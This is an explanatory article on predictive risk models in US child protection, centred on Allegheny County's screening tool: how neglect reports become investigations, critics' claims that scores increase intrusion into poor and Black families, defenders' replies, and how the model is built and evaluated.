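# Predictive risk scores in child protection and the charge that they increase intrusion into families

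## How does a report about a family become an investigation?

Child protection agencies are public bodies that receive allegations of child abuse and neglect and decide whether and how to respond. In the United States, states or counties run them. Since 2016, a few of these agencies have used predictive risk models, which are statistical models that use existing government records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a court ordering a child into foster care. Staff are shown a risk score, which ranks a child against other children and is not itself a probability. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (the Allegheny tool). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in its intake office in August 2016. The county's page on the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare.

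Critics argue that predictive risk scores draw more poor, Black and disabled families into investigations that are themselves harmful. Defenders answer that screeners do worse without a score, and that scores help direct a limited number of investigations to the children in most danger. Judging either claim requires knowing what happens between the call reporting a family and an investigator's first visit, and which of those steps a score can change.

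### One neglect report, step by step

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh has a six-year-old in her class who keeps arriving hungry and in dirty clothes. She calls ChildLine, Pennsylvania's 24-hour hotline. She is a "mandated reporter", which means the law requires her to report suspected abuse because of her job. Nationally, professionals made over 70 percent of the reports that agencies took up in 2023, and police and school staff made more than half of those, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. Members of the public can call too, and the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services lets them do so anonymously.

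State staff first sort the call. A report alleging abuse as defined in state law becomes a "CPS" (Child Protective Services) report, while most other worries about a child become "GPS" (General Protective Services) reports. *General Protective Services*, a page of definitions from the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a children's charity, lists typical GPS concerns, including homelessness, a caregiver's drug use or mental illness, poor supervision and a family's inability to provide basic necessities. The teacher's call would almost certainly become a GPS report.

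The label matters a great deal, because the state then passes the report to the county, and the county's freedom to act depends on it. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every CPS report. With a GPS report the county may choose. One can see why a legislature would draw the line there: a CPS report alleges that someone did a defined wrong to a child, while the GPS category takes in both the parent who cannot pay for heating and the parent who leaves a toddler alone all night. The discretionary pile is also much the larger one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 93,650 Allegheny reports from January 2010 to September 2019 and found that 85 percent were GPS. (The second and third of these authors led the design of the Allegheny tool, which is worth remembering when their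 results come up.)

A call screener in the county's central office must now decide whether to screen the teacher's report in, which sends it on for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. The screener has the caller's account and can look up everyone named in it in a county data warehouse that holds records of past child protection contact, arrests and dealings with other county services. Until August 2016, screeners had only these sources. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county expected screeners to check the records but gave little guidance on how to weigh them, and could not tell whether anyone had looked. Supervisors reviewed each recommendation. Screeners never found out what happened to the families whose reports they screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve.

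Over the decade, screeners sent on 44 percent of GPS reports. Who called seems to have mattered. The shares Rittenhouse and colleagues publish imply that screeners sent on about seven in ten reports from law enforcement and about three in ten anonymous ones, though some of that difference must come from the kinds of trouble police see.

Since August 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The model estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years if the county investigates, and the screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household. In two cases, the screener sees a notice instead of the score. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the high-risk protocol sends the report to investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. If the score is below 11 and no child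 is under 12, the tool recommends screening out the report, but the screener can reject that recommendation without anyone's approval. At first, only about 4 percent of reports met the conditions for this recommendation. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and decides whether to investigate. The tool also scores CPS reports, but those go to investigation regardless of the score.

The parents have had no part in the process so far, since the screener works from the caller's account and from files. If the screener closes the report, no investigator visits, and the family may never learn that somebody reported them or that a model scored them. Allegheny staff, however, can offer a family services in place of an investigation, which presumably means talking to them. Under one track of the *Screen-Out Refer Process*, a policy of Georgia's child welfare agency (DFCS), staff tell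 a screened-out family that a report came in and help them find support nearby.

If the screener sends the report on, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, which is how many parents first learn of the report. The investigator talks to teachers and relatives and may collect medical records. Pennsylvania's statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, calls this an "assessment" when the report is GPS, and gives the county 60 days to decide whether the report is valid and whether to accept the family for services. Investigators do not see the risk score, so they could not share it with parents who asked, and it should not directly affect what they decide.

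Abuse reports have tighter deadlines. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Child Protective Services 2022 Annual Report* (2023) states that the county must see the child at once, or within 24 hours if it has already made sure the child is safe. It must reach a finding within 30 days, or 60 with a documented reason, and in 2022 most investigations needed the longer period. The county records a report as "founded" when a court has acted on it, "indicated" when its own staff find substantial evidence of abuse, and "unfounded" when the allegation does not meet the definition. Founded and indicated reports both count as substantiated. Counties substantiated 11.6 percent of the 39,486 CPS reports the state received in 2025, so nearly nine in ten of these compulsory investigations ended without a finding of abuse.

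The state must delete an unfounded report from its database after a little over a year in most cases, but counties may keep the information indefinitely to help with future risk assessments.

The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case. While a case is open, a social worker monitors the family, and the parents take up services such as counselling or parenting classes. A county can open a case without substantiating any allegation, and the state's record-keeping rules provide for unfounded reports that a county accepts for services. Parents can refuse services, but if the county has concluded that protective services are in the child's interest, the statute directs it to start court proceedings when they refuse.

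Removal is the last step. Under the GPS rules, no county worker may take custody of a child without a judge's authorization, and courts order removal when there is an imminent and unresolved threat to the child. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that 9.2 percent of the GPS reports that screeners sent on led to a child's removal within three months, compared with 5.3 percent of reports in CPS, the abuse category. These rates are not quite comparable, because screeners had picked out the more worrying GPS reports while every CPS report went through. Across all GPS reports, including those that nobody investigated, the rate was 5.4 percent. Neglect reports, which the law lets screeners decline to investigate, therefore led to removal about as often as abuse reports.

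### How many families this reaches

The federal government counts these steps every year from state data. The latest edition of its report, the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, came out in January 2026 and covers the fiscal year to September 2024. Its main figures appear in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a blog whose author thinks agencies have become too reluctant to intervene. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, and screened in 47.1 percent of them. That left 2,058,720 reports for an investigation or an "alternative response", a softer track in which a worker assesses the family and offers services without ruling on whether maltreatment happened. Agencies substantiated maltreatment of 532,228 children, about 16 percent of those who went through either track. Neglect was by far the most common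 kind, affecting 65.4 percent of victims, compared with 15.7 percent for physical abuse, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America.

Far fewer children enter foster care. The research organisation Child Trends counted 169,045 in the 2025 fiscal year, slightly more than the year before (*State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States*, 2026).

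These totals are less reliable than they look. Several states cannot say how many reports they screen out, so the Children's Bureau estimates the number. Substantiation rates range from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, but states define neglect differently and require different standards of proof, so the rates are not directly comparable. A 16 percent substantiation rate also does not mean that the other 84 percent of children were safe. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which an unsubstantiated report predicted later reports and children's outcomes almost as well as a substantiated one. This suggests both that investigators miss maltreatment and that a formal finding is less informative than its legal weight implies.

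Pennsylvania leaves its GPS reports out of the federal data, so the national figures omit the reports that the Allegheny tool helps to screen. In 2024 the state received 176,496 GPS reports and 41,070 CPS reports. Nationally, agencies screened in 57.6 percent of reports in 2017 and have screened in a smaller share every year since. Any measure of what happened in one county after it adopted scores should account for that decline.

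A yearly count also understates how many families are ever investigated, because childhood lasts eighteen years. Based on federal case records for 2003 to 2014, an estimated 37.4 percent of American children, and 53.0 percent of Black children, go through an investigation by age 18. *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact* gives 28 percent for White children and 32 percent for Latino children. The method, which demographers also use for life expectancy, combines the rates at each age as if one group of children had lived through all of them. The result therefore reflects the conditions of those years, not the experience of an actual generation. The yearly rate at which agencies investigate or assess children has since fallen, from 47.8 per 1,000 in 2018 to 40.6 in 2024.

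Black residents make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of all reports there involve a Black child. This racial gap exists before a screener or a risk score assesses the reports.

### Judgement, checklists and models

Agencies have three ways of making screening decisions, and in practice they mix them. One is unaided judgement, which Allegheny relied on before 2016, when a trained screener worked from a phone call and some records, under a supervisor.

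With a manual checklist, every screener answers the same questions. On an older form from Washington State's children's department (DCYF), the screener ticks items in several columns, one of which covers whether the allegation, if true, would meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. If every column has a tick, the report goes on to an investigation or assessment. If not, the screener uses a second list that covers only risk. Many agencies buy a ready-made system. One of the best known is Structured Decision Making, which is the screening tool at Maine's Office of Child and Family Services, according to its *Intake Screening and Assignment*.

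A checklist mostly covers what the caller says happened and whether it falls within the law. The Allegheny tool, a predictive risk model, instead computes its score from the recorded history of the people in the household and leaves out the nature of the new allegation. *Using algorithms in child welfare*, an earlier and broadly favourable Child Welfare Monitor post, explains that the designers did this on purpose because they wanted screeners to think about the risk of future harm as well as whether a call met the definition of maltreatment. As a result, two families who draw identical complaints can get very different scores, and one family can get much the same score whether the caller describes a bruise or a messy kitchen.

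An agency can use a score at three points. It can run a model before anyone has made a report, using records such as those from a child's birth, to choose which families to offer help. It can run one when screening reports, as Allegheny does and as Douglas County, Colorado, has done with a model from the same designers. It can also run one after an investigation has opened. Los Angeles County piloted such a model after three children from families already known to the agency died of abuse. Supervisors used it to identify open investigations in which nothing looked immediately dangerous but the family seemed likely to come to the agency's attention again, and to give those cases extra attention. A score at that stage cannot bring a new family under investigation, but it can change how closely the agency looks at a family it is already investigating.

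## Why do critics say risk scores lead to more intrusion into families?

Critics argue that risk scores direct more investigations at poor families because public services keep records on them and very few on rich families. A model built from those records gives poor families higher scores, and those scores, together with the rules attached to them, lead to more investigations. In the critics' account, the visits harm families and create new records, which raise the family's next score. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, brought this argument to a wide audience in *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book about three computer systems in American welfare programmes, including the Allegheny tool. Lawyers, social work scholars and campaigners have since extended it.

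Each of these is a separate factual claim. Critics could be right about the files and wrong about the visits.

### From a county file to a home visit

Suppose two mothers seek help for the same drinking problem, one from a county-funded clinic and the other from a private doctor. In her Scientific American article *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, Eubanks explains that Allegheny's data warehouse regularly collects data from jails, probation, county mental health services, the benefits office and public schools, but none from private doctors or nannies. If a neighbour reports both mothers, the model has a treatment history for only one of them.

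The county does not dispute this part of the criticism. Erin Dalton, who then ran its data office and later became director of human services, told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor." She added that the data could still help protect children.

Oversampling does not prove unfairness, though, because poor children may also face more danger. To show that the files exaggerate the difference, critics need a measure of maltreatment that does not come from the files. Emily Keddell, a social work scholar at the University of Otago in New Zealand, cites one in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019). Researchers asked young people in American detention centres whether they had suffered abuse, and then looked for court records of it. Among Black youths, 83 percent said they had and 19 percent had a record. The figures were 86 and 12 percent among White youths, and 79 and 7 percent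 among Hispanic youths. Similar shares of each group reported abuse, but Black youths were the most likely to have a record and Hispanic youths the least likely. The Hispanic result does not fit the idea that officials over-record every disadvantaged group. The study also compared races rather than incomes, so it is indirect evidence about poor families.

The county published a rebuttal of Eubanks's work in January 2018. Eubanks (2018) replied that the county's own statement implied that using public services raised the score for 55 percent of families. She took this as confirmation of her criticism, and it does support her for a majority of families. Presumably, using services left the score unchanged or lowered it for the other 45 percent. She could not look further because the county and the designers refused to release the model's weights, which set how much each record raises or lowers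 a score.

A higher score for a poor family is an error only if the child in that family is in no more danger than a child with a lower score. The county cannot check this using the outcome the model is trained to predict, because that outcome is removal from the home, which officials and judges decide.

Eubanks and the county also disagreed over whether a high score "automatically triggers" an investigation under the high-risk protocol. Eubanks calls a process automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, and the ACLU likewise describes these investigations as mandatory in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*. The county had promised that a score would never override a worker's clinical judgement. How often supervisors use their override matters more than the wording, as does whether staff investigate reports just above the cut-off much more often than near-identical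 reports just below it.

Eubanks argues that if most of the racial gap comes from the calls, limiting screeners' discretion removes a chance to discount a prejudiced report. People in Allegheny reported Black families about three times as often as White families, and biracial families about four times as often. According to a 2010 study, screeners then sent on 69 percent of reports about Black and biracial children and 65 percent of those about White children. Eubanks may be right, but her figures suggest that screeners were not using their discretion to discount prejudiced reports, since on average they widened the gap slightly.

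Critics then argue that the visit itself does harm. In a 2025 blog post for the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a campaigning group, its director Richard Wexler describes investigators who search cupboards, strip-search children and leave whole families traumatised. Some investigations are surely like that. But the argument holds only if the typical investigation, including the many that end within two months and lead to nothing, does the child more harm than good.

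Each investigation adds an entry to the county's files, whatever the investigator finds. In *Pittsburgh Misuses Big Data to Target Poor Children for Foster Care* (Youth Today, 2018), Wexler wrote that the designers count earlier reports among the strongest predictors and that families have almost no way to get out of the database. Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, in *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey for the ACLU, call this a feedback loop, in which agencies watch some communities because they have watched similar people before. Eubanks suspects a second loop, in which parents who fear a high score may avoid public services, and the strain of coping alone may produce the neglect that the model predicted. If she is right, we would expect some families to drop benefits or treatment after an agency adopts scoring.

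### What "more intrusion" can mean

Critics tend to blur three complaints. They say that agencies investigate more families than before, that they investigate the wrong families, or that they look harder at families already under investigation. Each complaint can be true without the others, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Samant and colleagues ask whether the tools spare families with low scores or only add to the number under scrutiny. In Allegheny, screeners sent on about 44 percent of neglect reports over the periods before and after scoring combined, or about 440 of every 1,000. If a score led staff to investigate 500 of the same 1,000, intrusion would clearly have risen. To confirm the complaint that scores increase intrusion, researchers would have to show that the share of reports screened in rose after scoring began, relative to similar places without a score.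 Since the national share has been falling, even an unchanged share in Allegheny could count as a relative increase. A share that fell at least as fast as elsewhere would refute the complaint.

A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the tool's effect on investigations from that of another reform. When the county launched the tool in August 2016, it changed its rules on field screens, which are visits that staff make to some families before deciding whether to investigate. It lowered the age below which a child had to get one and gave staff more freedom to order them for older children. An essay in Boston Review (2024) says the tool altered the screening process but questions whether it raised the stakes of the office's decisions.

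If staff still investigate 440 families but 100 of them are different families, the number of investigations would not show the change. Researchers would have to compare what staff found in the 100 new investigations with what they would have found in the 100 they dropped. The complaint holds up if the new families turn out to be safer than those they replaced, or if the unwarranted gap between Black and White children widens. It fails if the new investigations reach more children in danger and the gap does not widen.

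It is hard to decide which families were the "wrong" ones. If the test is whether the agency went on to open a case, the agency is judging its own decisions. Keddell calls this circular because investigators, though they do not see the score, know that somebody thought the report worth pursuing. Injuries treated in hospital and deaths from maltreatment are more independent measures, and researchers in New Zealand have tested a model against both.

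Critics disagree about how many high-scoring reports are false. Eubanks says the county admitted that 30 percent of the highest-scoring cases were thrown out as baseless, and she calls that error rate unacceptable. Wexler says the vast majority of reports are false, even among those with the highest scores. They cannot both be right if they define "false" the same way. Wexler may be counting every family without a formal finding of maltreatment, but the lack of a finding is a poor guide to whether a child was safe. Neither figure is evidence against the tool unless screeners working without it would have sent on fewer baseless reports.

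The complaint about closer scrutiny has little bearing on Allegheny's tool, which critics write about most, because investigators there do not see the score. It applies mostly to models that flag open cases for review, which Samant and colleagues distinguish from models that help to screen reports. One example is Rapid Safety Feedback, which the company Eckerd Connects sold to several states. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the federal Administration for Children and Families, recommends predictive models for supervising open investigations and monitoring families whose children remain at home, as well as for hotlines. An agency could use models on open cases in these ways without investigating any more families. The complaint would be right if flagged families faced longer investigations and more removals than similar unflagged families and their children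 were no safer for it, but not if a flag only made a supervisor reread the file or if the extra attention prevented injuries.

Some popular evidence does not bear on any of the three. Wexler reported in a 2025 post that Allegheny removed children in 2022 at a rate more than 50 percent above the national average, after allowing for child poverty. That rate deserves an explanation, but to connect it with scoring he would need the county's rate before August 2016 and some idea of how many removals began with a report that screeners would have closed without the score.

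### Better scores or a smaller system

Critics who agree on the argument so far want different things. Samant and colleagues found that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C. had considered predictive tools by 2021, and that at least 11 states had one in use. They want agencies to publish the data and policy choices behind each tool and to let families contest its use. They also suggest using the models to assess agencies rather than families, by examining how well agencies perform and which services help reunite families. Most of these proposals are for better tools, but they also ask whether the money would do more good if agencies spent it on families before a crisis.

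Keddell thinks that scores make existing inequalities look objective, but she concedes that many of her criticisms also apply to human decision-makers, and she wants researchers to compare the two in the settings where people use scores. Eubanks rejects the premise that officials must ration help by risk, though she does not insist on ending poverty before anyone improves child protection. Her universal remedy is well-funded public programmes, decent wages and support for anyone caring for children.

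Others want far less child protection of any kind. Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the system "family policing" and argues for its abolition. *Building a World Without Family Policing* describes how she came to that position after decades of work that began in the 1990s with the policing of Black women. In a post for NCCPR (2019), Wexler, whose board Roberts sits on, borrows Eubanks's phrase "poverty profiling" and credits Roberts with extending the analysis to race. *Torn apart* (2022), a review of Roberts's book on the subject on the blog Child Welfare Monitor, calls the book "sadly misguided" in its history and data but grants that it makes some valid points about the system's flaws.

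Stephanie Glaberson, who represented parents in Brooklyn before becoming a researcher at Georgetown Law, has moved from one camp of critics towards the other. In 2019 she published a list of worries about biased data, badly chosen outcomes and secrecy. In *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing*, Glaberson (2024) still held to that list but warned that concentrating on it misses the larger problem. She borrows the idea of epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people when others discount them as sources of knowledge. Child protection already discredits what parents know about their own children, she argues, and a score computed from police, court and agency records does so on a larger scale. Her description fits Allegheny on this point, because a report there can be scored without anyone asking the parent a question.

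If a study showed that scores sent investigators to the right homes, it would answer much of what Samant and colleagues and Keddell object to. It would not persuade someone who thinks the investigators are the danger and that a more accurate score would only make a harmful system more efficient. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, an essay about New York City, accepts that emerging research has not found that algorithms widen disparities for Black children. It still objects to them, arguing that claims of fairness help to legitimise a coercive system.

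### Compared with what?

Before the launch, Allegheny County commissioned an ethics review from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. The county published it in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), and it is still the clearest statement of the case for scores. (Wexler complained in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, in *Many problems with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that one reviewer was a colleague and co-author of one of the designers. That is a fair point about independence, but the argument has to stand or fall by itself.)

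Dare and Gambrill point out that somebody decides about every report, with or without a model. An agency that refuses to use a score still makes mistakes, because its screeners read the same skewed files, may associate poverty with danger, and tend to notice whatever confirms their first impression. Dalton said in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that staff should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year on "incredibly imperfect information". Dare and Gambrill argue that a more accurate model wrongly flags fewer families and misses fewer children. Missed children are easy to undercount, because people tend to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act. Dare and Gambrill found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available.

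The score's designers, Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and their colleagues, supplied evidence that unaided screening was biased. They had studied reports from the years when every child under seven had to get a field screen, meaning staff visited the home before deciding. After these visits, staff were more inclined to screen out Black children than White ones. For children seven and over, where no visit was compulsory, they were more inclined to screen in Black children. Screeners with little information were apparently biased against Black families. This is good evidence against leaving screeners to guess, but weaker evidence for a score, because home visits corrected the bias.

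Another argument is that investigators can visit only so many homes, so each visit to a child in little danger takes time that a child in real danger needed. A score would then mostly change which homes they visit. Dare and Gambrill hoped that better targeting would reduce unwarranted intrusion, though they did not expect to eliminate it. The argument about limited visits assumes a fixed number of investigations, but Allegheny's rules do not fix the number. They also favor investigation, because screeners need a supervisor's approval to set aside a top score but not a low one. To keep the total level, screeners would have to close more reports in the middle of the range.

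The defenders' reply depends on accuracy, which Dare and Gambrill overstated. They wrote that predictive models in general make fewer errors than checklists or even very good professionals. Keddell cites a New Zealand study at an intake office in which social workers judged future harm correctly 60 percent of the time and the model predicted it correctly 66 percent of the time, a modest improvement. A review of many such studies found that statistical tools did better than people on average, but about equally well in some settings and worse in a few, particularly where decisions were complex. Illinois dropped the Eckerd tool in 2017 after it rated more than 4,000 children as having at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years and missed children who did come to serious harm. An agency therefore has to show that its own model is more accurate than its own screeners.

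Dare and Gambrill also addressed racial bias. They agreed that predictive policing can be unfair, because stopping young Black men more often creates records that are used to justify further stops. They argued that child protection differs because a high score prompts someone to find out what is happening in the home and then help. They approved the tool on the condition that staff respond with support rather than punishment, intrude as little as possible, and have enough resources to do both, and that the county not use the tool to cut budgets. The county accepted the review, but its published response described the investigation itself as the intervention that follows from a score. The contrast with policing holds if investigations are mostly a way to find out and help, but even with a more accurate model it mostly disappears if they frighten families and offer little.

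Critics can also dispute what risk scores are compared with. The think tank FREOPP asked in 2026 whether frontline workers should go on making life-and-death decisions without all the available information, a question to which it is hard to say yes. But a county could give screeners the same records in a readable summary without a score, or send someone to the home more often before deciding, as Allegheny once did for every child under seven. Eubanks would add the option of spending the county's money on childcare, food and housing, so that fewer teachers had a hungry child to report.

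## What does a family's risk score predict?

Allegheny County describes the score on its website as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts only court-ordered removal within that time. The county has evidence that removal and harm are correlated. They are still different outcomes, and the claim that a score beats a screener's judgement is mostly about predicting removal.

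### How the county turns records into a score

The designers built the second version of the model, which the county introduced in December 2018, from reports made between April 2010 and July 2014. They made one row for each child in each report, 82,211 rows in total. They attached to each row 451 pieces of information from child protection files, jail and juvenile probation records, mental health and addiction services, and birth certificates, plus the poverty rate in the family's ZIP code. A birth certificate shows, for example, the mother's age and education and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery.

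The first version, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, also counted food stamps and cash benefits, and Eubanks objected to that. The county later dropped those records for a reason unrelated to the criticism. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) explained that the benefits data had changed and no longer matched the data behind the original model. The county also added the new allegation, which the first version left out, because screeners asked for it and had more confidence in the score when it was included. Descriptions of the Allegheny tool as ignoring what the caller said are therefore out of date, and the same family can now get different scores for a reported bruise and a reported messy kitchen.

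Race is not among the variables. When the designers tested the first version with and without it, accuracy barely changed. Black children made up 37 percent of the test data, but 56 percent of the top-scoring group when the model included race and 51 percent when it did not. Leaving race out narrowed the difference only a little, and other records, such as arrests, are correlated with race.

The designers kept only the 45,801 rows, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated, and marked whether a court had placed the child in foster care within two years. The model is therefore trained only on reports that past screeners thought worth investigating, but the county also uses it to score reports they would have closed. Suppose screeners used to close reports from callers with an obvious grudge. The files would not show the grudge, the training data would include few such families, and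 the model might score them too high. The designers knew about this problem. Data that followed families after reports nobody acted on would be ideal, but no agency has it.

Next comes the regression. Each piece of information, x, gets a weight, b, and the model adds up the weighted values for a child and converts the total into a probability:

z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + b451x451

probability of removal = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

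An ordinary regression with 451 variables tends to give weight to coincidences in the data. The designers used a variant called LASSO, which minimizes the error on past data plus a penalty, λ(|b1| + |b2| + … + |b451|), that grows with the size of the weights. A variable that improves the fit too little to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The designers set λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest, and 126 variables kept a weight. More elaborate methods that combine hundreds of decision trees ranked families about equally well, and the designers preferred LASSO partly because staff can more easily trace an error through a list of weights. The county published the 126 variables and in 2019 offered the weights on request. Eubanks had said the county refused to release them.

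Finally, the designers sorted the probabilities and cut the list into 20 equal bands, scored from 1 for the lowest to 20 for the highest, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five percent. The top three bands hold 15 percent of children, but about 24 percent of reports include a child in one of them and meet the rule for top scores, because a household's score is that of its highest-scoring child. A family gets no score if the county holds nothing about it beyond ages, sex and an address. This was the case for about one report in ten in April 2017.

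### Which rules are in force

The cut-offs that turn a score into a default decision have changed since 2016, so a description of them that is right for one year can be wrong for another.

| Period | Model | Default is to investigate | Default is to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Version 1: one regression for removal, one for a new report | Removal score of 18 or higher ("mandatory screen-in") | No rule |
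| From December 2018 | Version 2: LASSO, removal only | Score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger | Score below 11 and every child 12 or older (added by April 2019) |
| In force in April 2024 | Version 3, introduced in July 2019 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | Score of 1 to 12 and every child 7 or older |

The bottom row gives the latest published cut-offs, from Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a summary of research on the tool. Version 3 still seems to be the current model, and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) call it the most recent version. The table simplifies the start date. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), the Stanford researchers whom the county hired to evaluate the tool, date the full switch to late October 2019.

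The rule for low scores has changed most. By 2024 it could apply to a family with a score of 12 and a seven-year-old at home, so it must cover more than the original 4 percent of reports. The county says supervisors regularly override both defaults.

### How well the score ranks children

Researchers usually measure a model like this by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not remove. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

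The designers first reported about 0.77 for Version 1. They later found that they had let siblings be split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. Siblings share most of their records and are often removed from home together, so the test was too easy. The corrected figure was 0.70. The same error may explain why an early experiment with a decision-tree method reached 0.88, while a similar method reached only 0.76 on properly separated data.

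Allegheny County published an AUC of 0.76 for Version 2 of its model, with 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which reports a randomised trial of a related model in a Colorado county, gives 0.76 for Colorado and 0.72 for Allegheny. The Allegheny figure comes from an internal county report of 2019 and may describe a later version, because the county had to revise the model that January when some of its data changed. With either figure, when one child in a pair had the predicted outcome and the other did not, the model gives the wrong child the higher score roughly one time in four.

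An AUC of 0.70 is a moderate result, and the county has sometimes described it badly. Its FAQ called the figure an "accuracy" of 70 percent. Readers could easily take that to mean that 70 of every 100 predictions come true, which an AUC doesn't measure.

A better test is whether the model outperforms a simpler method. In 2017 its designers compared it with a rule that people could apply by hand, which flagged a report if anyone in it had been in at least two other reports in the past year. The rule flagged 21 percent of reports, and courts removed children in 15 percent of those. When the model flagged the same number of reports, courts removed children in 27 percent of them.

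The county also points to California, where researchers including Putnam-Hornstein compared a model patterned on Allegheny's with the risk checklist from Structured Decision Making. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model rated most at risk, 74.9 percent went into foster care, against 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the checklist picked out. Comparing the tools on foster care could be unfair, since Nash (2017) explains in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* that the checklist's makers built it to predict new reports. But the model also did better on new reports, with 29.5 percent of children in its top group having three more, compared with 12.7 percent in the checklist's. The researchers had an interest in the model, and they tested both tools on past data, where no worker could overrule either one.

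### What a score of 20 means for 100 children

In Colorado, the screen shows the probability behind each score. The estimated chance of removal within two years is under 0.5 percent for a child who scores 1, 14 percent for a child who scores 15 and 48 percent for a child who scores 20.

The model predicts that courts will remove about 48 of every 100 children who score 20. That is the highest possible score, yet the model still estimates that these children are slightly more likely than not to stay at home. It predicts 14 removals per 100 children who score 15 and fewer than one per 100 who score 1. A score of 15 is three quarters of 20, but the predicted probability of removal is less than a third as large. Colorado workers had both the score and the probability on the screen but, as far as Grimon and Mills could tell, discussed only the score.

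The 52 children are false positives only in the sense that they were not removed from home. Some may have had parents who maltreated them in ways that fell short of what a court requires, and some may have stayed at home because the agency helped in time. Others will have been in no danger. The prediction can't distinguish these groups.

The 48 percent may also be too high for the county that ran the trial, where 2 percent of reported children entered foster care during the study. If one in twenty reported children scored 20, and 48 percent of those entered foster care, that group alone would be 2.4 percent of reported children. But follow-up was shorter than two years, and perhaps fewer than one in twenty children there scored 20, so the comparison is a reason for caution about the figure and doesn't disprove it.

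Allegheny's own figures for Version 2 show errors in both directions. Out of every 1,000 investigated reports in the test data, about 238 met the high-risk rule. Courts removed at least one child in 113 of those and none in the other 125. They also removed children in 98 of the 762 reports that the rule did not flag. The rule caught a little over half of the families who lost a child to foster care, and more than half of its flags were false alarms in the narrow sense that no removal followed. (Elsewhere in the same document, the county puts the removal share among flagged reports at 43 percent instead of 48, which would mean more false alarms.) A screener still decides what happens to reports without a flag.

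### Why the designers did not try to predict deaths

Agencies care most about preventing a child's death, but deaths are rarer than court orders, so an equally accurate score for deaths would be wrong about a larger share of the children it flagged. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the children who will suffer some outcome and 5 percent of those who won't. If 20,000 children in 100,000 will suffer it, the model flags 16,000 correctly and 4,000 wrongly, so four flags in five are right. If only 100 will, it flags 80 correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so fewer than two flags in a hundred are right. The model distinguishes between children equally well in both cases, and its flags are less often right in the second only because the outcome is rarer.

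Los Angeles County and the software company SAS developed a pilot called AURA to estimate the likelihood of a "tragic outcome" for children already in contact with the county's child protection agency. By October 2014 the pilot had correctly flagged 171 children and wrongly flagged 3,829, about 22 false alarms for each correct one. Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, told the county's supervisors that so many false alarms could overwhelm the agency. He also complained that nobody outside SAS could see how the variables affected a score, and the county gave up AURA.

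Rapid Safety Feedback, the Eckerd tool that Illinois dropped in 2017, failed in a slightly different way, because its probabilities were wrong whether or not it ranked children accurately. If its 90 percent estimates for more than 4,000 children had been right, at least 3,600 of them would have died or been seriously injured within two years, which is implausible. Both cases are good reasons for caution about predicting rare events and buying models that an agency can't inspect. They are weak evidence about the Allegheny tool, which predicts a much more common event and whose variables are public.

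Allegheny's designers also considered predicting deaths and near-deaths. They found only 21 children who had died or suffered critical injuries from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report between April 2010 and February 2015, far too few to fit a model. Screeners had closed 10 of those 21 reports. Formal findings of maltreatment were also unsuitable, because they mean little for neglect reports in Pennsylvania. The first version predicted new reports as well as removals, but the county dropped new reports in 2018, leaving removal as the only outcome. Families in custody disputes drew repeated calls and scored high for that reason, and the racial gap is widest at the point where people decide to call.

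### Is removal a fair stand-in for harm?

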